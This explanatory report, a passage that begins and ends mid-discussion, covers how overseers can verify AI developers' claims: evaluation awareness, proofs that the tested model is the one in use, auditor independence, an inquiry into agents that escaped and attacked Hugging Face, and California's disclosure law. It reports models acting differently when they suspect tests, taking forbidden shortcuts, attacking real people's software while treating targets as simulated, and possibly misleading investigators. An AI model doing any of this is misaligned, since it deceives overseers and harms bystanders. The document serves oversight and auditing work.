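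Testing through ordinary accounts is harder to evade, because a developer that cannot identify the auditor has to treat all its customers well. The auditor can also ask the same questions through the official test access and compare the results. Suppose 3,000 questions produce no dangerous answers through the official access and 30 dangerous answers through ordinary accounts. If both routes led to the same system, the chance that all 30 would come through the ordinary accounts would be less than one in a billion.

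Like the road tests of Volkswagen's cars, such a result would show that the two systems behave differently, but not why. The developer may have cheated, or the hospital may have switched off a filter without telling anyone. Ordinary accounts are also unsuitable for some tests. An auditor who asks hundreds of questions about nerve agents no longer looks like a patient, and the service may block the account. An outside customer also cannot find out what a model would do without its commercial safeguards, which OpenAI was measuring when its agents escaped.

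An auditor with access to the program's code, standing instructions, training records and logs can look for a rule that treats testers differently and find out who wrote it. But the developer could hand over files for a system that nobody uses. Cryptographic and hardware proofs can help show that the files match the system people use.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further and argues for giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so long before any release, so a test of the finished model could not have caught them. It adds that many risks depend on a firm's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it is trying to become such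 an evaluator, and an evaluator who works inside a firm may find it harder to stay independent. But its point about timing holds, because evaluators cannot use surprise tests or ordinary accounts to examine a model that the public cannot use yet.

These methods work better together. Testers can use ordinary accounts to check whether customers get the system that passed the test and, if they don't, use internal access to find out why.

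### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise tests, but an AI model can learn to do this without anyone intending it, since test questions often look artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results can mislead the overseer even when the developer is honest.

Models are good at telling tests from real use when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real conversations. Each model's score was how often it would rank a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of the three large American developers scored higher than its predecessors, and all three have since released more capable models.

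Some models also raise the possibility without prompting. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which voiced awareness of tests rose from 20% to 80% during training. For later models, Anthropic counted only cases in which awareness of a test appeared to affect the model's choices. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, it found such cases in about two-fifths of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with about a third for the models before it. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company with publishing these figures but complains that it hardly estimates how much the model's behaviour changes, or in which direction.

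Suppose a model always answers safely when it classifies a question as a likely test, which it does for 90% of test questions but never in real use. If the hospital ran 3,000 trials without a failure, only about 300 would be evidence of how the model treats patients, and the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1% instead of 0.1%. The hospital could not easily pick out those 300, because a model's output does not always show which questions it classified as tests.

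There is some evidence that a model may behave better when told it is being tested. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single artificial task.

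OpenAI found a difference in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. A model's behavior may therefore depend more on its guess about what the testers want than on whether it suspects a test.

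An episode in *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, shows how such a guess can go wrong. A model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing to pour a liquid might be correct. It then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and did so. Another result in the study concerns DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it voiced suspicion and in 39% of the others. This does not show that suspicion made it safer, because an obviously dangerous task may both look like a test and be easier to refuse. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also reports that models refused more often when they suspected a test, but treats this as a correlation.

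Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested give mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, adding or deleting reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly, but in another it had little effect on open-weight models' answers. An overseer therefore cannot apply a standard correction to test scores and has to measure the effect of suspicion for each model and kind of task.

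Believing that a situation is unreal can also lead a model to do serious harm. In July 2026, during a hacking test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into software belonging to real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. A developer should not be able to dismiss a failed test for that reason alone.

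Overseers can make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations, and can compare the results with the system's behaviour in actual use. OpenAI has begun to track this difference, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that policymakers standardise outside evaluators' access and keep models' reasoning readable. Outside access matters because the developer usually holds the records of actual use, and a dishonest developer could cherry-pick them as easily as test results.

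If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, and an auditor finds no code, instructions or training rewards designed to cause this, the difference is a fault in the system and the developer may be blameless. But a developer that knows about the difference and advertises the test results without mentioning it is misleading its customers, even if every figure is accurate.

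## Proving that the model tested is the model in use

An auditor may test a model thoroughly and still have to take the firm's word that customers will get the same one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for cases where a provider secretly runs a different model from the one it advertises and bills for.

A firm that swaps the tested model for another usually does so to save money. Besides switching to a smaller model, it could use a quantized copy, which stores the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) less precisely. The copy is cheaper to run but sometimes less accurate. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that customers also can't check a firm's hidden instructions or how much reasoning it lets the model do before answering. Differences in either could lead two chatbots with identical weights to give patients different advice.

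A mismatch between the model tested and the model in use does not by itself show that the developer acted in bad faith, because someone else may have caused it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions that routing services, which pass customers' requests to model providers, could secretly switch models to save money, and that attackers could tamper with replies. Hospital staff could also install the wrong version by mistake.

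### Detecting a substitute from outside

An auditor with a genuine copy of the advertised model can compare its answers with those of the service. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. The auditor generates many answers to each question with the genuine copy, scores them, and sees where the service's answer ranks among them. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. Over many questions, a cluster of high or low ranks suggests a different model.

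This comparison is harder because honest providers choose different settings, such as how much randomness to allow. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that accounts for these differences by measuring how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. A change of settings tends to make all the answers more or less surprising together, whereas occasionally substituting another model produces a few answers that stand out. The test corrects for the common shift and counts the answers that still stand out.

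TokenRhythm tried the test on 26 honest services and on simulated dishonest ones in which a cheaper or older model gave 10% of the answers. Each audit used 200 requests and cost less than 16 cents in fees.

| Advertised model and its substitute | Type of request | Chance of detecting the substitution | Highest false-alarm rate for an honest service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by an older version | Short answers, fixed settings | 33% | 3.5% |
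| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by an older version | Ordinary use | 69% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by a cheaper relative | Short answers, fixed settings | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by a cheaper relative | Ordinary use | 100% | 6.9% |

When TokenRhythm adjusted Zhu and colleagues' test to tolerate the same range of honest settings, the test detected none of these substitutions in the short-answer trials. When the older Qwen model came from its developer's platform, TokenRhythm's own test missed it in ordinary use at a 10% substitution rate and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%.

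Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many wrong accusations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services substitute models. At the rates in the bottom row, an auditor would catch all 50 but also flag about 66 of the 950 honest services. The auditor should repeat the test with fresh questions before accusing anyone. If the two runs were independent, an honest service would fail both only about 0.5% of the time.

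These methods suit open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An auditor of a closed model would need a copy from the developer and some assurance that it was genuine. TokenRhythm's test also counts a provider's default instructions as legitimate variation, so a chatbot could pass even if hidden instructions had changed its advice.

### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment ties a firm to one model before the audit starts. The firm puts the model's files through a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The string identifies the model because changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same one.

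The firm gives the overseer the fingerprint before the audit. The auditor calculates the fingerprint of the files they test and checks that it matches. Later, an inspector can do the same with the files on the hospital's server. The fingerprint should also cover the chatbot's standing instructions and filters, since a firm could change those without changing the weights. Any later update, even an honest repair, changes the fingerprint, so the overseer needs a rule about which updates require another audit.

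Fingerprinting takes little computation and works for a model of any size. Its final check is weak if the chatbot runs on the developer's own servers, because an inspector sees only the files that the developer presents. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "deployment integrity gap", in which a firm can keep committing to the audited model while it runs another. The hidden-query audits of the lender have the same gap, because the lender could commit to one program's decisions and use another program for its customers.

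To check that customers are getting answers from the committed model, an overseer might put their questions to that model again and compare the answers. Alimoğlu (2026) tested such a check in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*. The check accepted any answer close enough in meaning, to allow for ordinary variation in wording. It accepted 44 of 45 honest answers and rejected 104 of 105 answers that belonged to other questions. But it accepted 27 of 29 fabricated answers to the right question, and running the model more times didn't help. Setting the tolerance separately for each answer caught 19 of the 29. The check can therefore expose a crude fake, but a good substitute model may give answers close enough to pass.

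### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend wants to prove to him that they differ. The man puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again, and his friend tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would guess correctly half the time, so her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

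A firm can prove in a similar spirit that a particular model produced a particular reply, without disclosing the weights. Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype published in November 2026, does this in four steps:

1. The firm converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary computer arithmetic can give slightly different results on different machines.
2. It makes a commitment to the converted weights, which customers download.
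3. For each request, it produces a proof that the committed weights lead from the prompt to the output.
4. The customer's computer checks the proof against the commitment.

FlashProve's test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Earlier systems had reached about 13 billion, and the largest model in Scaramuzza and colleagues' tests had 3.5 million. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment takes 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests. The commitment time works out to about 6 seconds per billion weights, compared with the 124 to 142 seconds that *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports for smaller models in a different proof system. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds, but producing one takes 72 to 94 times as much computation as an ordinary reply.

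The proof covers less than a customer might assume. Solberg (2026), who presents a rival system in *Sable*, explains that FlashProve handles up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time and by default checks only one of them, the token that the model ranks most likely to come next. It does not check the random choices that chatbots normally make between likely words. A reply also still passes if somebody cuts it short, even if that removes a warning at the end.

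Solberg's own system proves every token of a reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply stops. Proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. The conversion to whole numbers also changes the model. The converted version's first choice of token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. The proof covers the converted model, so an auditor has to test that version.

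*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster but weaker check. The firm commits to every intermediate value in the model's calculation, then reveals the values along one path through that calculation. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof. The check exposes some of the weights and covers only part of the calculation.

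Song is developing proofs that would let a firm run its models as it normally does, without converting them. So far, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights takes 450 seconds.

Proving every answer may be too expensive, but a hospital could ask for proofs of a random sample, as Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest for busy services. Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, and each evening the hospital picks 100 at random and demands a proof covering the whole of each one. If each proof cost 50 times as much as an ordinary answer, this would raise the computing bill by half. If the firm had used another model for 10% of the day's answers, the chance that all 100 in the sample came from the tested model would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If the firm had used another model for only 1% of answers each day, the hospital would catch it on about 63% of days. The check works only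 if the firm doesn't know in advance which answers the hospital will pick.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a record of the software loaded there, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone can check this signed record, called an attestation, with the manufacturer's public key.

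*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such hardware for both the audit and the service. The developer and the auditor first check the attestation to confirm that the sealed area is running the agreed software. The developer then sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor the encrypted test. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer cannot train the model on the questions because it never sees them. After the test, the hardware signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the model and the test to the result, and the statement goes into a public log.

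When a patient later uses the chatbot, it runs in another sealed area, which will not start if the model's fingerprint differs from the one in the log. Each reply to the patient comes with an attestation that links the reply to the model and the model's test result. This closes the deployment integrity gap for every reply with a valid attestation. These checks would also detect when a hospital had installed the wrong version by accident.

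Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Sealing the model multiplied the cost by 2.2. The sealed area could not use a graphics chip, which multiplied the cost by another 21.7, to about 48 times the cost of ordinary use. Schnabl and colleagues expect this to fall to about 5 times with graphics chips that support sealing. Companies already sell sealed chatbot services on such chips, and Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI is testing one.

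Miller also describes how the protection can fail. In one recent breach, the provider had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. In another, the sealed area worked as designed, but the software inside it had a flaw that let an attacker run malicious code. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services. Four volunteer reviews, including his own, missed a weakness in a third company's encryption.

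The hardware could also be compromised. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that untrusted suppliers pose severe security problems for checks built into chips. They expect determined states to be able to get around such checks until the technology improves greatly. A hospital faces weaker opponents than a state does, but it also has fewer means of inspecting a chip.

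### Where the trust goes

Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that zero-knowledge auditing "relocates" the need for trust rather than removing it. An overseer relies on the soundness of the cryptography and the link between the proof and the product, instead of on the firm's honesty about the calculation.

| Technique | What the firm's word no longer has to settle | What the overseer depends on instead |
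|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Whether two sets of files are the same | An inspector who can reach the files actually in use |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether the committed model produced this output | The mathematics, and the program that checks the proof |
| Trusted execution environment | What ran in the sealed area | The chip maker, the software inside, and someone who checks the attestations |

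This resembles Luhmann's system trust, since a doctor who sees that a proof has passed does not know the experts whose work it relies on. Mathematics has no motives and cannot betray anyone. But people write the checking program, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's paper, its formally proved protocol and its running code all match. Outsiders can at least look for differences, because the code is public.

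Sealed hardware fits Luhmann's idea less well. The attestation depends on one company's secret key, so the overseer has replaced trust in the developer with trust in a chip maker or cloud provider, which could also break its word. This is worthwhile if that company gains nothing from the chatbot's success, but that is less clear when the company sells AI services itself, as Amazon does. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model or the test.

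In the earlier calculation with a 20% chance of dishonesty, the risk after a reported pass was 3.0%. If every developer had to prove its result and could not hide failed runs, that risk would fall to 1.1%, which comes from the test itself.

No proof can make up for a badly chosen test, or for a model that behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Baker and colleagues note more generally that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show whether the rule addresses the danger.

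These techniques also cannot reveal what people at the firm know or have concealed. If a manager had suppressed an engineer's report of dangerous answers, every proof would still be valid. An attestation might record which model was running when an accident happened, but it would not show that the firm had failed to tell the regulator about the accident. Baker and colleagues therefore propose whistleblower programmes and staff interviews alongside the technical checks. Both are ready to use now, but they work only if some people who know about a violation are willing to talk or are bad at lying.

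## Choosing and paying the auditor

An outside auditor can look for concealment that no cryptographic proof would reveal, but the overseer then has to trust the auditor as well as the firm. Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, argued that this problem never quite goes away. People who cannot check a stranger's work appoint a guardian to do it, such as an accountant, an inspector or a licensing board. But guardians also know more than the people they protect, use their own discretion and work out of sight, so they are hard to trust for the same reasons as the stranger. Anyone appointed to watch the guardians is one more party to trust.

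A weak auditor can be worse than none. Shapiro noted that some swindlers seek inspection in the hope of getting an incompetent or corrupt inspector, because a pass attracts customers. Every auditor requires some trust, but an overseer can look for one who would gain little from a false report.

When the audited firm selects, pays and can dismiss its auditor, the auditor may gain a great deal from giving a favorable report. Shapiro pointed out that a single client could provide half or more of an accounting firm's revenue, so losing that client over an honest bad report could ruin the firm. Even without a bribe, the client can choose a lenient auditor, and auditors who compete for clients have a reason to soften their standards.

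Suppose a laboratory earns $200,000 a year in profit from testing a developer's chatbots and expects to keep the work for five years. If a truthful but unfavorable report would lose it the client, telling the truth would cost it $1 million. With a 5% chance that anyone exposes a false report, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make lying less profitable, on average, than telling the truth. With a 50% chance, a penalty of just over $2 million would be enough. If the developer had no say in who got the work, the laboratory would not risk losing it by reporting truthfully.

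### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists tested several remedies at once in the Indian state of Gujarat, working with the state's environmental regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The regulator certified the auditors and could decertify any who filed false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

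Despite these safeguards, nobody thought the reports were reliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The economists left 240 under the old rules and randomly chose the other 233 for a package of four changes:

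1. The economists assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

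Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7% of those plants as over the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen or paid them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

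About six months after the last audits, the plants' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Capping the most extreme readings roughly halves that estimate. The worst polluters accounted for almost all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It seldom threatened to close plants just over the limit or cut off their power, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where readings exceeded ten times the limit.

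The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests they helped, but all the auditors under the new rules became eligible at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also think the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without repeat readings, for example, would let auditors take the money and keep inventing results. They caution that the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

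### What carries over to AI

The same auditor reports differently depending on who chooses and pays it, and this is the finding most likely to carry over. Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

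Repeating an auditor's checks is harder for an AI system than for a factory chimney, where a second team can take the same measurements with the same instruments and compare them with a legal limit. Two competent teams might disagree about whether a chatbot's advice is dangerous. Repetition works best for tests with fixed questions and agreed marking, on a model whose digital fingerprint shows that it hasn't changed between tests. To check an auditor's conclusions about the firm's honesty, a second team would have to reread some of the records and interview some of the staff again.

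The small number of leading AI developers also weakens random checks. If each audit has an independent 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of having at least one of those audits repeated, while an auditor who has only two clients and falsifies both reports has a 36% chance. An overseer of a few large developers should therefore have someone else repeat part of every audit.

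Random assignment needs a pool of competent auditors, and few organisations can yet examine an advanced AI developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business. Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because plants feared the regulator, so an honest report on an AI developer may change little if nobody with power over the firm acts on it.

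### AI auditing in 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessments of the most capable AI systems as of December 2025. Nonprofits such as METR and government institutes in Britain and the United States did some of this work, and OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models. Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. A few saw internal documents or a model's written reasoning, usually under confidential contracts that gave the developer considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. Evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Most assessments examined a model at one moment and included little about how the company managed risk.

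The law does little to stop firms from choosing and paying their own auditors. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors but does not require them to hire any. Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they search and find nobody qualified. New York City goes further for automated hiring tools, requiring a yearly bias audit by someone with no financial interest in the tool or its user, but the employer or the seller can still choose and pay the auditor.

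Brundage and colleagues want auditors with access to confidential material to regularly check leading developers' safety claims and practices. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover a particular system. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues set as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more internal material and examine the whole organisation. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. A pass at the lowest level is therefore weak evidence that a developer is honest, and any firm that advertises an audit should state its level.

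Under one proposal, private organisations would do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists. An accreditation programme would certify auditors by tier and speciality. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme and could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Their findings would lapse when the audited system changed enough to invalidate them.

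Most of these ideas are sensible, but Gujarat's auditors were already certified and risked losing their certificates, and 29% of their readings still falsely showed compliance. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the firms they audit, but none of their eight recommended next steps would change who pays. Some contributors to the paper work for METR and Apollo Research, which might carry out such audits and so have an interest in how the market develops.

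### The terms of the investigation at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much an audit depends on the terms of access. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August. OpenAI had invited them and agreed to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. One question, which OpenAI added, was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

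Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. Wijk and colleagues, the investigators, give the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The questions limited the investigators more than the dates did. The security alert of 27 June fell within the agreed period, but none of the seven questions covered OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation.

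The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI said it had shut down and encrypted. They therefore had to rely on the transcripts OpenAI selected. To test that selection, they picked random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

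During the second visit, the team matched only 3 of the 15 messages about the attack in its sample to their authors. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity, and supplied many more transcripts. On the third visit, the team traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and probably matched another six to their authors. OpenAI had also supplied the copy of the message board, so this check was better at exposing gaps than at exposing coordinated deception. Any auditor can still use the same method of checking one set of records against another.

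Three people had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that the model made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers can't verify this statement, but it is more useful than saying nothing about the cuts. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed some emphasis and tone in response.

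METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. It also depends on developers to invite it back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging firms from bringing in outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An unpaid investigator can fear losing access much as Shapiro's accountants feared losing fees.

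In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI with bringing in respected researchers. They object that a company with a financial stake in the outcome decided who investigated and what they saw, and that three people had only six days to investigate such a complex event. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, agreed publicly that such investigations should not depend on companies volunteering. METR nevertheless called OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent.

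These judgments are compatible because OpenAI provided much more data when the investigators asked, but the original plan was for a single two-day visit. A less cooperative firm could have stopped providing data after that visit, when the investigators had seen less than a third of the relevant activity.

According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI also engaged other outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help prevent a repeat of the incident. Such advisers may do excellent work, but the firm is their client. When a company mentions outside experts, an overseer should ask who receives their full findings and who can stop them from publishing.

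### Contract terms to check

A regulator or large buyer can often settle these terms before an audit begins. An overseer who receives a finished audit can ask for the contract and check it against the same list.

| Term | What the contract should provide | What to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The overseer picks the auditor, or draws one at random from a qualified pool | A right for the firm to dismiss the auditor before the report is out |
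| Scope | The overseer sets the questions and dates, including questions about the firm's public statements, and the auditor can extend them if the evidence leads elsewhere | Limits that only the firm can change |
| Access to records | The auditor draws samples directly and tests them for gaps against a second set of records | A selection by the firm, with only its word that nothing is missing |
| Access to staff | The auditor chooses whom to interview and can speak to them without managers present | Interviews only with people the firm nominates |
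| Right to publish | The firm can correct errors and request cuts for stated reasons; the auditor discloses the cuts, and the overseer receives the full version | A veto for the firm over the conclusions or the publication date |
| Payment | A fund outside the firm's control pays a fixed fee, whatever the findings, and the auditor discloses any other income or free services from the firm | Renewals, bonuses or consulting work that depend on pleasing the firm |
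| Repeat checks | A second team with no stake in the result repeats part of the work without warning, and serious discrepancies reduce the first auditor's pay or cost it future work | Confidentiality rules that prevent anyone else from checking the work |

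## Requiring disclosure and protecting those who report

An auditor may spend a few days at a firm, while its employees see its systems and records all year. Disclosure laws are meant to give outsiders some of that knowledge, either by requiring the firm to publish or report it or by protecting employees who do.

Some disclosures mainly protect against unreliable systems. If the seller of the hospital's X-ray program publishes the program's miss rate for each type of scanner, the hospital can stop using it on the scanners where it does badly. Lists of known limits and reports of past accidents are useful in the same way. But all these disclosures depend on the seller's honesty, because a seller that wants to deceive the hospital can leave out the worst scanner.

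To expose bad faith, an overseer needs information that the firm cannot change after seeing the results. For example, the firm could file a dated plan before testing begins, listing the tests, the pass marks and the number of runs. If the plan lists 12 tests and the brochure reports 11, the hospital can ask about the missing one. A legal duty to tell the truth gives the firm a reason to answer honestly, and reports from employees can show what its managers knew.

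There is some evidence from medicine that fixing plans in advance makes a difference. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After researchers began registering their trials publicly in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other practices also changed in those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. The earlier researchers need not have been dishonest, since anyone who chooses what to measure after seeing the data can fool themselves. Registration removes that choice, whether or not the researchers are honest.

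### O'Neill's doubts about transparency

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill doubted that openness does much for trust, arguing that deception damages it far more than secrecy does. Friends can keep secrets from each other, but a lie may end the friendship. Transparency rules make institutions release more material, but that material can still be false or slanted, so the public has more to read without a better way of telling what is true. O'Neill added that openness can make people less candid, because those who know that a report will become public have a reason to write it blandly.

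A developer could satisfy a publication rule with a 200-page safety report that describes hundreds of tests and omits the one that went badly. O'Neill's argument has less force when outsiders can check what the firm says. An overseer would find it hard to disprove "Our chatbot is safe", but could use the firm's logs to test the claim that "Version 4 gave no dangerous answers to these 3,000 questions, which we ran once, on 3 March". Firms could still lie, but an overseer could hold them to specific statements like this one. O'Neill's own view allows for this reply, since she thought that people place their trust well when they can question and check what they hear. A disclosure law is therefore more useful if it produces checkable statements and gives somebody the power to check them.

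### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does more to produce such statements than to check them. It covers developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which analyzed the nearly final bill, each large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The developer chooses its own commitments, and the law makes them binding without setting a standard of safety.

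Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A false claim about missed tumours would therefore fall outside the law, and the hospital would have to rely on contract and consumer law.

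Two less prominent provisions help expose bad faith by letting investigators establish what a firm had promised on a particular day. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

The law also bans "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the exception, for a statement "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement has to meet both conditions to escape the ban. If a developer wrongly announces that its model cannot help anyone make a dangerous virus, the outcome depends on why it was wrong:

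- If the developer had tested the model properly and believed the results, the exception applies.
- If it believed the claim but had hardly tested the model, it acted in good faith but not reasonably, and it has broken the law.
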